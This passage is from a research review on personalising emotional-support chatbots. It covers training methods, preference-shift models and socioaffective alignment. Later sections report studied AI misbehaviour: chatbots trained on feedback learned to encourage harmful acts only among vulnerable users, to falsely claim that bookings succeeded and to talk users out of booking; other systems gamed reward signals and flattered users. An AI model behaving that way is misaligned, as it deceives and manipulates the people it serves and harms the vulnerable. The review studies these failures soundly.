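The models were better at recognising a suitable reply than at writing one. Given four candidate replies to an uncertain preference, two of them suitable, they picked a suitable one 82% of the time, but when they wrote their own, only 37% were suitable. When told which strategy to use, they carried it out on 95% of turns, so their main weakness is in choosing to check in the first place. Giving them an accurate record of the user's preferences made almost no difference, and detailed instructions often just made them hedge everywhere. Training four small open models to choose the right strategy raised the share of suitable replies from 48% to about 66%.

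The annotators were reading other people's conversations, and most of the preferences weren't about emotional support. Someone who is crying might find a check-in considerate the first time but irritating by the fifth.

### Asking first or learning from corrections

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) compare two of the routes directly in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*. Their system, PAHF, asks a question before acting if its memory holds nothing relevant, and updates its memory if the user corrects it afterwards. They tested it against versions with only one of these abilities, on household robot tasks and online shopping. The agents went through one round of learning and testing, then another after the simulated users' preferences changed. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents got right in each test.

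| Version | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Asks first | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Learns from corrections | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the version that only asked questions before acting ended up doing worse than one with no memory. Once it had stored an answer, it stopped asking and kept acting on the old answer. Corrections fixed this problem. Asking questions as well added only 0.5 to 3.4 points in the tests over corrections alone, but it spared users many early mistakes.

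Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of mistakes. Suppose there are *T* interactions, the user's preferences change *K* times, and a share γ of the interactions are ambiguous. In each ambiguous one the system asks *k* questions, and each question divides the remaining possibilities evenly among *m* answers. If the system also updates after the first error following each change, the expected number of mistakes grows no faster than

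*K* + γ*T* / *m*^*k*

With 100 conversations, two changes, 20 ambiguous conversations and two questions with four possible answers each, that comes to 2 + 20/16, or about 3.3, up to a constant factor. Without corrections, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of conversations, because the system never detects the changes.

The proof assumes that the user points out the first mistake and that the correction reveals the right action. That's reasonable when a robot brings Coke and the user wanted Sprite. But in June, the woman who got a plan for her next meeting may just say thank you and close the app. PAHF would discard the thank-you as uninformative and leave the note from March unchanged. The check-ins that Dey and colleagues' annotators liked could catch some of these cases, because the system questions a stored preference without waiting for a complaint.

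If she says she doesn't want a plan, the system still has to decide what to write down. Replacing the old note with "wants listening, not advice" would repeat the original error, because she may want a plan again by September. PAHF gives the example of a user whose favourite drink is Coke but who prefers tea when sleepy. The equivalent note here would record that she wanted practical advice about her manager in March, and wanted someone to listen in June, a few weeks after her father died. A model that reads both has some reason to ask which she wants this time.

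She may not want her father mentioned at all. Zheng and colleagues' participants disagreed about this. One didn't want the chatbot to return to things they had vented about, and another wanted it to keep everything, good and bad. A third suggested blocking some memories for a while and restoring them later, because people change.

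## How are models trained to fit their support to the individual?

An accurate record of the user helps only if it improves the model's replies, and in Dey and colleagues' tests, training improved the replies more than such a record did. Training requires some signal of which replies are better, and the methods below differ mainly in where that signal comes from.

### Adding a profile without training

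The simplest method requires no training. The developer puts a profile or case summary of the user into the model's input and instructs the model to take it into account. MindTailor (2026), for example, builds its summary from a person's earlier posts.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy*, tested two ways for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to use its memories of the user. Before replying, the model either summarised its memories or retrieved the three most relevant ones. Two LLM judges scored the replies from 1 to 5 for how well they suited the user. Both methods did slightly worse than the same model without either step (3.69 and 3.63 against 3.73 from one judge, 2.73 and 2.80 against 2.86 from the other).

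Gaps this small may be noise, and each user had only about four memories. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, models got higher ratings when they had a much longer history, though the judge was generous. Larger models probably make better use of a profile than small ones, which may do nothing useful with it.

### Learning from its own rewrites

Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support*, have the model produce its own training examples, in two phases. The first phase trains it on a limited set of emotional support conversations, so that it can give basic support. The second phase is a loop:

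1. The model replies to a user.
2. It criticises its reply in light of the user's personality, emotional state and situation, and rewrites it.
3. Direct preference optimisation, a training method that uses pairs of replies, makes the model more likely to write the second version and less likely to write the first.
4. The improved model starts again with new replies.

For the perfectionist whose presentation failed, the first version might be "Don't be too hard on yourself" and the rewrite might ask which part of the talk bothers them most. After training on enough pairs like this, the model should ask the question straight away.

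The researchers report fewer unhelpful replies and a smaller gap between what users prefer and what the model writes. This is plausible, because Dey and colleagues' models were much better at recognising a suitable reply than at writing one. But the second phase relies on the model's own judgement, so if the model wrongly predicts that perfectionists want a list of their mistakes, the training will make it provide one more often.

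### Criteria written for each user

Zheng and colleagues' own method, PereGRM, uses a separate reward model that writes new criteria for each user. An LLM judge receives the user's memories, a description of their personality and the situation. It writes down what a good reply to this user would do, then scores the model's reply on whether it understands the user's feelings, whether its style and strategy suit that person, and whether they would feel supported.

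The reward combines the three scores, *a*, *b* and *c*, each between 0 and 1, into a harmonic mean:

3 / (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*)

A reply that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 gets 0.54 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.7. The model therefore can't make up for a style the user dislikes by understanding the user perfectly. Incoherent or padded replies also incur a penalty. During training, the model writes several replies to each message, and the higher-scoring ones become more likely.

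The memories came from real people's chats with AI, but a language model inferred the personalities and wrote the messages asking for support. The dataset covers 2,780 users.

The most useful comparison is with PERM, an earlier method that trains for empathy without using information about the individual. The table shows scores from the DeepSeek judge, which didn't score replies during training. One test used randomly chosen new users, and the other used people with a personality type missing from the training data.

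| Training of Qwen3-8B | Random new users | New personality type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.86 | 2.82 |
| Generic empathy (PERM) | 3.11 | 3.22 |
| Criteria for each user (PereGRM) | 3.50 | 3.32 |
| PereGRM, averaging eight rounds of scoring | 3.58 | 3.38 |

Writing criteria for each person added 0.39 over generic training with random users, but only 0.10 with the new personality type. Under the other judge, which had also scored replies in training, the gains were 0.14 with random users and 0.30 with the new personality type. It's unclear when personal criteria help most, though they improved on generic training in all four comparisons. The test also favoured PereGRM, because it scored replies against criteria written for each user, which is very close to what PereGRM trains for.

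Zheng and colleagues then checked whether the trained model was using the memories. It scored 4.34 with the right memories, 4.20 with none and 3.47 with another user's, so it was using them. But the wrong memories lowered the score about five times as much as the right ones raised it. Real systems rarely mix up users completely, so the test with another user's memories is an extreme case.

It's also hard to say what a high score means. Three trained annotators rated 30 replies on the same dimensions, and the average correlation between pairs of annotators was only 0.12. In one of the paper's examples, a user is upset that someone dismissed their experience of restaurant work. PereGRM's reply calls the frustration valid and lists skills that would transfer to other jobs. Zheng and colleagues see this as a response to the user's strong self-esteem, but the reply would suit almost anyone in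 that situation.

### Rewarding each reply for its own effect

PereGRM trains on single replies, so it may give too little credit to a question that doesn't comfort the user but makes the next suggestion much better. Scoring only the end of the conversation doesn't solve this, because every reply, including the bad ones, then gets the same credit.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, reward each reply for the progress it makes. One language model plays the user, and another judges how each reply changes three unmet needs: to be understood, to be comforted, and to feel able to act. The needs form a point (*x*, *y*, *z*), and (0, 0, 0) means that all three have been met. The distance still to go is

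*φ* = √(*x*² + *y*² + *z*²)

and the reward for a reply is the distance before it minus the distance after it:

*r* = *φ*(before) − *φ*(after)

Suppose a user starts at (3, 4, 0), which is a distance of 5. A comforting reply brings them to (3, 0, 0), a distance of 3, so the reward is 2.

A simpler scheme would penalise each reply by the distance that remains, so the comforting reply would score −3. In a different conversation, good early replies might bring the user to (1, 0, 0) before a clumsy one pushes them back to (2, 0, 0). The clumsy reply would score −2, higher than the comforting one, because the replies before it had already reduced the distance. MICA's reward ranks the two correctly, giving 2 to the comforting reply and −1 to the clumsy one.

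Zhang and colleagues tested both schemes on Qwen3-8B using EMPA, a benchmark of 30 conversations with simulated users. Before this training, the model scored 13.3. When training compared replies from all stages of a conversation, the remaining-distance reward raised the score only to 18.2, and the progress reward to 38.5. When training compared only replies at the same turn, the scores were nearly equal, at 31.5 and 34.0 respectively. This fits the explanation, because replies at the same turn can benefit from the same number of earlier replies.

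MICA also gives a reply credit for what happens afterwards. It adds up the later rewards, shrinking each by a further 5% per turn:

*R* = *r*₁ + 0.95*r*₂ + 0.95²*r*₃ + …

If a question gets a reward of 0 but the next reply gets 2, the question's total is 1.9. The method runs four practice conversations for each scenario. It compares each turn's total with the totals at the same turn in the other conversations, and each turn's immediate reward with the immediate rewards across the whole group. It weights the two comparisons equally.

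On EMPA, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 15.7 to 58.2. Training the same model on whole-conversation scores, with the same simulated users, raised its score only to 28.2. The larger Qwen3-32B gained less, rising from 68.9 to 84.2.

However, the judge doesn't distinguish well between replies. In the paper's sample conversation, a user celebrates finally learning to park, and the model praises them for twelve turns. The judge gave eleven of the twelve replies the same score, one point on each need. A model can evidently earn steady rewards from this judge by being encouraging.

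### Priorities that shift during a conversation

MICA's judge applies the same general criteria at every turn. But CARE, which Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, has a separate model write a new scoring sheet for each turn. The sheet divides a total weight of 1 among understanding, comfort and practical help, and lists specific criteria under each.

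In one of their cases, the user has a leaking pipe and a brother who won't respond. The sheet gives practical help a weight of 0.45, understanding 0.30 and comfort 0.25. The reply averages 3.5 out of 5 for both practical help and understanding, and 2.5 for comfort, for a weighted score of 3.25. In another case, a parent blames themselves for their son's withdrawal, and the weights for practical help and comfort are swapped. The same three scores would then give 3.05.

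The model that writes the sheets first trained on 1,500 examples that another language model had written for existing support dialogues. It then trained on 2,800 pairs of replies, each judged by three people, and received a reward when the reply that most of them preferred scored higher on its sheet. On 166 new pairs, the reply people preferred scored higher 59% of the time and lower 29% of the time, and the rest were ties. Before any training, these figures were 49% and 37%.

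Training on human choices also changed the weights. Comfort now had the largest weight in the early turns, and understanding overtook it around the eighth turn. This resembles ESConv's default order, except that ESConv's supporters explored the problem before comforting.

Huang and colleagues then used the sheets to train chatbots in simulated conversations. Fifteen annotators with backgrounds in psychology compared replies from CARE, MICA and an earlier method, RLVER, without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, they chose CARE 51.5% of the time and each of the others about 24%. Their choices are better evidence than the benchmark scores, which depended heavily on which model judged the replies. On EMPA, the same version of CARE scored 95.8 with a DeepSeek judge, 83.5 with Gemini and 38.4 with GPT-5.5. A DeepSeek model had also scored the replies during training.

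The comparison may also understate MICA's performance. Huang and colleagues trained their own copy of MICA. It scored 28.1 on EMPA with Gemini as the judge, compared with the 58.2 that Zhang and colleagues reported with the same base model and judge. Shorter practice conversations could explain some of the gap. On another benchmark, EQ-Bench 3, all three judges rated CARE less warm than MICA.

When Huang and colleagues gave the three dimensions equal weights, CARE's score on a third benchmark fell from 91.4 to 64.2, and with fixed criteria it fell to 41.6. So adapting to the moment matters a lot, at least with simulated users. But the scoring sheets depend only on the conversation so far, so two people who typed the same words would get the same sheet. As with the chatbots trained on ESConv, the gains don't come from knowing the individual.

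### Testing guesses about the user

A system can also learn without any change to the model itself. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue*, describe UKA, which collects written lessons about what to do in which situation and tries to work out what the current user needs. At each turn it does the following:

1. It keeps up to three guesses about the need, such as "wants someone to listen" and "wants a plan". It calculates how probable the user's latest message would be under each guess and converts the results into probabilities. For example, average log-probabilities of −1 and −2 per token would give two guesses 73% and 27%.
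2. It retrieves lessons that fit the conversation and the likeliest guesses.
3. It writes four possible replies and simulates the user's response to each one under each guess. A reply is informative if the simulated responses differ a lot.
4. It picks one reply. While collecting lessons, it looks for replies that are informative and unlike what it already knows. In normal use, it looks for replies that are informative and close to its lessons.

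Suppose one reply scores 0.3 for being informative and 0.5 for similarity to the lessons, and another scores 0.1 and 0.8. While collecting lessons, UKA subtracts the similarity score from the informativeness score, so it picks the first reply (−0.2 against −0.7). In normal use, it adds the two scores and picks the second reply (0.9 against 0.8).

An informative reply isn't always kind. Offering a plan to the woman who cried at her desk in June, a few weeks after her father died, would be informative, because she would ask for details if she wanted one and pull back if she didn't. It would also be the wrong thing to say to her. While UKA collects its lessons, only simulated users receive such replies. In normal use, though, it still gives informativeness the same weight as the lessons by default.

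Xu and colleagues measured how simulated users felt at the end of a conversation. With the model Qwen3-235B, the average score was 63.4 with ordinary instructions and 82.9 with UKA. Removing the guesses about the user lowered UKA's average to 79.2, and removing the lessons lowered it to 70.5. The lessons, which give general knowledge about how to support people, therefore contributed more than the guesses about what the individual user needed.

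The size of the gain also depended on which model played the user. When a different model, Seed-36B, provided the support, UKA beat ordinary instructions by 13.8 points if DeepSeek-V3 played the user, but by 5.7 points if Claude did. DeepSeek-V3 had also played the user while UKA collected its lessons. Human annotators who didn't know which system was which preferred UKA's conversations to those from ordinary instructions 65% of the time. They preferred UKA to a system that stores lessons but doesn't track the user's needs 57% of the time, a result that could be due to chance with roughly 160 pairs of conversations.

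### Contextual bandits

A contextual bandit is a simpler kind of learner that chooses between a few fixed options. It tries them, measures how well each one works, and increasingly chooses those that worked in similar situations. In *Using Adaptive Bandit Experiments to Increase and Investigate Engagement in Mental Health*, Kumar, Li and colleagues (2023) built a system that uses bandits to assemble text messages. One bandit, for instance, decides whether a message should explain why an exercise might help. Users rate the messages from 1 to 5.

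For each option, the bandit estimates the rating that option will get, given things like the user's mood, and tracks how uncertain the estimate is. Before each message, it draws one plausible rating for each option and picks the option with the highest draw. An option with an uncertain estimate sometimes gets a high draw and is tried again. As ratings accumulate, the draws settle near the true values and the bandit picks the better option more often.

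Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which ratings run from 0 to 1. On average, people in a good mood rate a message 0.875 with the explanation and 0.5 without it, while people in a low mood rate it 0 with the explanation and 0.25 without. The bandit learned to send the explanation mostly to people in a good mood, whose ratings averaged 0.14 higher than under random choice.

This makes it harder for researchers to find out what works, because the bandit collects no more data on options it no longer chooses. In a second simulation, one message really was better than the other. With 100 users, random assignment detected the difference 87% of the time and the bandit 72%.

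Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, tested bandits on real people. For four weeks, 54 participants, mostly young adults at a university, received a daily message encouraging physical activity. They first answered questions about their mood, stress and confidence, and wrote a few lines about their day. The system then picked one of five methods at random:

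- a fixed message, chosen at random
- a fixed message, chosen by a bandit
- a message in which a language model chose the technique and the wording
- the same, with the person's earlier messages and ratings in the model's input
- a message in which a bandit chose the technique and a language model wrote the text

There were four techniques, such as pointing out the benefits of exercise or comparing the person with others. Participants rated each message for helpfulness.

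Participants found the language model's messages considerably more helpful than the fixed ones. Using a bandit algorithm to choose the technique didn't make the messages more helpful. Giving the model the person's history produced the highest average rating, 3.89 out of 5, but the three language-model methods didn't differ significantly. Interviews with nine participants suggested that they mainly wanted the message to acknowledge what they had just written.

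This is one of the few tests in which real people could compare a personalised system with a competent one that had no memory of them, and personalisation made no detectable difference. But the study was small. Each method would have received only about 300 ratings even if everyone had answered every day, and many participants dropped out. The bandit also learned one set of rules for everybody rather than a separate set for each person. Memory might matter more in emotional support, because someone in distress has more at stake than someone who wants encouragement to go for a walk.

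### Whose reactions the systems learned from

Few of these methods learned anything from the people they were meant to help.

| Method | What it learned from | Part played by real people |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evolution (Ye and colleagues) | The model's own rewrites | None in the rewriting phase |
| PereGRM | Scores from an LLM judge | Their old chats supplied the memories |
| MICA | Simulated users and an LLM judge | None during training |
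| CARE | Human choices between replies, then simulated users and an LLM judge | Annotators chose the replies they preferred |
| UKA | Simulated users' replies | None while it collected lessons |
| Bandits (Kumar and colleagues, Hofer and colleagues) | Ratings of messages | Users rated the messages they received |

The simulated users make it easy to practise thousands of conversations, but a model trained on them learns which replies work on another language model, and those replies may not comfort a person. CARE used human annotators, but they chose replies to someone else's problem. Only the bandit algorithms learned from the people who received the messages, and the feedback covered only how helpful a message seemed at the time.

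## Why can giving users what they prefer fail to help them?

Users rate a reply when they read it, but any benefit may only show weeks later. By then, the conversations may also have changed the standards users apply when judging the system.

Users can like a response and regret acting on it soon afterwards, so a rating given before they act can overstate how much it helped. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Some users had Claude write messages to romantic interests, ex-partners and relatives. They often accepted the drafts with a word like "perfect", but some who sent them came back to say that they had regretted it instantly, or that "it wasn't me".

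Asking users again later helps only partly, because even after two days, people in Nils and Rimé's film experiment didn't seem to notice that reframing had helped them.

### A model in which preferences change

Most training methods assume that a user's preferences stay fixed. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption in their dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is a standard model of decisions made in sequence, in which a system acts, receives a reward and finds itself in a new situation. The dynamic version has five parts, ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*⟩:

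- *S* is the set of possible situations, such as whether the user has spoken to their manager yet.
- Θ (theta) is the set of outlooks the user could have. An outlook, θ, includes their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge a reply.
- *A* is the set of actions open to the AI, which here means its possible replies.
- *T* gives the probability of each next situation and outlook, given the current ones and the AI's reply.
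- *R* gives the reward for each step. It depends on θ, so the same reply can score well under one outlook and badly under another.

Because *T* covers outlooks as well as situations, a reply today can change the standards that apply to replies tomorrow. The developer therefore has to decide which outlook does the scoring. One option is real-time reward, which scores each step by the user's outlook at that step:

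Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θₜ)

Another is initial reward, which scores every step by the outlook the user started with:

Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θ₀)

The two formulas differ only in the last symbol, but they can recommend opposite behaviour.

### Ten sessions about a bad job

Suppose someone talks to a chatbot ten times about a job that makes them miserable. At first, they want comfort and hope to do something about the job.

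If the chatbot only reassures the user, they rate each of the first five sessions 8 out of 10. By then they have given up on changing anything and want only to feel better, so they rate each of the last five sessions 9. By their original standards, each of those last five deserves a 3. If the chatbot also pushes them to act, for instance by suggesting that they write to their manager, every session gets a 7 by both standards.

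| Support | Total by current ratings | Total by original standards |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance alone | 5 × 8 + 5 × 9 = 85 | 5 × 8 + 5 × 3 = 55 |
| Reassurance plus a push to act | 10 × 7 = 70 | 10 × 7 = 70 |

A system that maximises current ratings will choose reassurance alone. A system that maximises the original standards will add the push.

Having the system plan over fewer sessions doesn't solve this, because reassurance already gets the higher rating in the first session, 8 to 7. Planning over more sessions can make things worse. If the user had rated each of the first five sessions of reassurance only 4, its total rating would be lower over ten sessions, 65 to 70. Over thirteen it would be higher, 92 to 91, and its lead would keep growing.

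Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a user who can change outlook once and can't change back. If average ratings after the change would be higher than any the system could get without it, a system that maximises current ratings over a long enough period will cause the change. Planning further ahead does sometimes help users. Clickbait, for example, attracts clicks today but reduces trust later, so a recommender system that plans ahead has an incentive to avoid it.

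### Good support also changes people

The example seems to favour the original standards only because of the story attached to the numbers. In the case of the perfectionist whose presentation failed, one chatbot helps them stop treating every slip as a disaster. They rate the first five sessions 8 and the last five 9, but by their original standards they would have given the last five a 3, because the chatbot didn't go through their mistakes. Another chatbot lists their mistakes in every session and gets a 7 each time.

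The totals are the same as before, but this time the list of mistakes scores higher by the original standards, while what most people would call progress scores higher by the current ratings. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with an example about conspiracy theories: a different story around the same mathematics can make the AI's influence look desirable. We can't tell from the numbers alone which outlook should count.

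A system held to the original standards could even work against a user's recovery. Updating its reward model from time to time might not help, because a user who is stuck may repeat the old preference. Following the original standards can also make someone miserable. In another of the paper's examples, a man wants above all to be a poet, and an AI that serves this ambition encourages him into a life he turns out to hate.

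Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, and find a weakness in each.

| Standard | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each step | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Ignores what they wanted before the AI influenced them |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
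| Natural shifts reward | The user's as it would have developed without the AI | Gives up on the AI helping them develop better preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each step, but the AI mustn't alter how their outlook develops | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The user's at the current step, with no planning ahead | Some harmful influence pays off at once |
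| Privileged reward | One outlook that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Every outlook the user could reach must rate the AI at least as good as no AI | Doing nothing may be the only option that passes |

ParetoUD, the most cautious of these, gives a sensible answer about the bad job under some assumptions. Suppose that having no chatbot scores 6 per session under both outlooks, or 60 in total. Reassurance alone fails because it scores only 55 under the original outlook, while the push to act passes with 70 under both. But if having no chatbot scored 8 per session under the original outlook, or 80 in total, both kinds of support would fail and the chatbot should stay silent.

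How a preference changed may matter more than when. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore, and argues that telling them apart requires understanding what caused them. A user who has thought through their options and decided to stay in the job has changed differently from one who has stopped thinking about it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that if people form preferences partly through interaction, the system helps produce the signals it is meant to optimise. With a support chatbot, this makes it hard to find any "true" preference that the conversations haven't influenced.

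### Socioaffective alignment

Carroll and colleagues' model would apply equally to a news feed, but a chatbot that someone confides in may have more influence, because people take advice more readily from those they feel close to. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that developers should study the relationship as well as the system. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning an AI with a person's goals while accounting for how the two influence each other socially and emotionally.

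Personalisation makes a chatbot feel more like a partner in a relationship. Kirk and colleagues list three features of close relationships: each side's behaviour affects the other, neither is easy to replace, and every meeting builds on earlier ones. Memory across sessions lets each conversation build on earlier ones, and it makes the chatbot harder to replace because a new one would have to learn everything about the user again.

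The danger is social reward hacking, in which an AI uses social cues to earn short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing. This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, an AI can learn to flatter users because its training rewards approval.

Kirk and colleagues describe three dilemmas in such relationships. An AI can give people what they want now or challenge them for their long-term good, as in the example about the bad job. It can help people make decisions, but the more it shapes their preferences, the harder it is to say the decisions are their own. And it can ease loneliness, but company that never disagrees may leave someone less able to handle compromise and conflict with other people.

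The paper offers no way to resolve these dilemmas, but it connects them to the psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness (feeling connected to others), which researchers can measure in addition to satisfaction. Most of the research it uses on how people respond to computers comes from single sessions, so its claims about long-term effects are still largely predictions.

### Isn't it paternalistic to override what people ask for?

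An adult who wants comfort without advice is entitled to it, and it isn't obvious why a chatbot company should overrule them. The person with the bad job may have good reasons to stay that they never mentioned, such as a sick child or a weak job market. They rate reassurance 9 after session five, so a developer who scores it as 3 is favouring their earlier preferences over their current ones. Sharma and colleagues, who worry about chatbots having too much influence, also warn that an AI that substitutes its own values for the user's risks disempowering them, even when the aim is to help.

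But a developer who trains on ratings also favours some of the user's preferences over others, namely those they have in the moment. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. Whatever the assistant does, it overrides one of her requests, so respect for her preferences can't settle what it should do.

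A chatbot can also do a lot between obeying and overruling. It can suggest writing to the manager and drop the idea if the user says no. It can ask at the start whether the user would like a nudge if they are still describing the same problem in a month, and remind them of their answer when the month is up. Neither takes a decision away from them. The objection is therefore convincing against a chatbot that secretly steers people towards what it calculates is good for them, but it doesn't justify training a chatbot to maximise ratings. (Emergencies are different. Sharma and colleagues argue that immediate safety should come before autonomy when someone is in acute crisis.)

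### An experiment with simulated thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a chatbot is trained on user feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had language models play its users. In each round, the simulated users talked to the chatbot and gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

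In the setting closest to emotional support, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or become violent. Some users gave the chatbot good ratings when it encouraged them. When all users did this, the chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds.

The researchers then changed the mix of users so that only 2% rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. Background descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The other users came across as independent and gave better feedback. The trained chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour among the vulnerable 2% and behaved properly with almost everyone else. The team reports that this also happened when the descriptions didn't call the vulnerable users gullible.

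This is personalisation, and it succeeded as measured by the training signal, because the system could get the highest ratings from both groups only by treating them differently.

The remedies they tried had limited success:

- **Adding safety data.** Examples of safe behaviour made little difference, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. They did improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks, which made the problem harder to spot.
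- **Filtering with an LLM judge.** Another model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it considered harmful before training. This often reduced the harm, but not reliably. In a separate setting, where a chatbot booked tickets and the booking tool failed, filtering stopped the chatbot from pretending that bookings had gone through. It learned to talk users out of booking instead.
- **Testing for sycophancy.** After training with 2% vulnerable users, the chatbot scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

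When the researchers had the trained model write out its reasoning before replying, that reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, but the result still supports part of the paternalism objection, because a system's claim to act in someone's interest is no evidence that it does.

The experiment is an early result from small models, and it can't show how many real users would reward harmful encouragement. The therapy conversations were only one reply long, so they show a system exploiting users' existing preferences but can't show it changing those preferences over months.

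### Training on real users' reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta later trained a chatbot on reactions from real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they built a reward model that predicts whether a user of Meta AI will give a message a heart, which happens to about one message in a thousand. They trained versions of the chatbot giving this prediction different weights, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each version on at least a million prompts.

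The version with the largest weight received 28% more hearts, with the greatest increases in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But its helpfulness score from a separate reward model fell by 16%. A version with a smaller weight received 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%.

The chatbot had become more cheerful, and it had also learned to say "bye" more often, in 2.8% of replies, up from 0.72%. In some conversations it said it turn after turn. People tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

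For emotional support, the loss of questions may be worse than the goodbyes. In one example, a user says they are having a bad day, and the original reply ends by asking what is on their mind. The reply that scored higher for hearts tells them that tough times are temporary and lists some resources. The training signal favoured a reply that did less to find out what was wrong. Han and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone felt better or worse afterwards.

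Meta's later work on social chatbots relies less on such reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Because user signals were noisy, the main reward came from trained annotators who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long tests, and one raised the amount of use among active users by 19.4%.

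The exception was version 12. The reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, well above the usual 50 to 65%, but active users used it 2.9% less. The team concluded that training had exploited flaws in the reward model, and now treats very high scores as a warning. It found the problem because it measured engagement separately. A version that raised engagement but left people worse off would have counted as a success in these tests.

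### How strongly do people prefer agreement?

People reward flattery less consistently than these results might suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded replies in three large datasets of human choices by how much each reply agreed with the user. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

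The exceptions matter for emotional support. When users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on replies to their own messages. The gap was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators in five countries to study differences in values. People judging replies to their own problems may be more forgiving of flattery, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

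The problem remains when an LLM judge replaces users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies. They then trained a small model with judges whose criteria either emphasised or played down these values. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The effect is modest, given that the values were chosen to produce it, but the training methods that rely on judges to score empathy and comfort could have the same weakness.

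Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The risk appeared rare overall, but it was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the risky ones got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. These figures are rough, because few users rate conversations and a language model assessed the risk from single conversations. But they suggest that ratings are least reliable for the kind of conversation in which people seek support.

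### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

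The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish the data behind it.

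OpenAI's tests had mostly looked good. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, judging by measures such as ratings and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update on the strength of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. The same kind of feedback had helped train the model, so it was a poor check on that training.

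OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user tests look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and offer users more ways to personalise ChatGPT. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period would detect users who soon tire of flattery but miss the person with the bad job, whose ratings rose from 8 to 9.

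## How can knowing the user make the support worse?

Training on ratings can teach a chatbot to flatter everybody. Accurate information about one user can also make the replies to that user worse, even if nobody trained the chatbot on their reactions.

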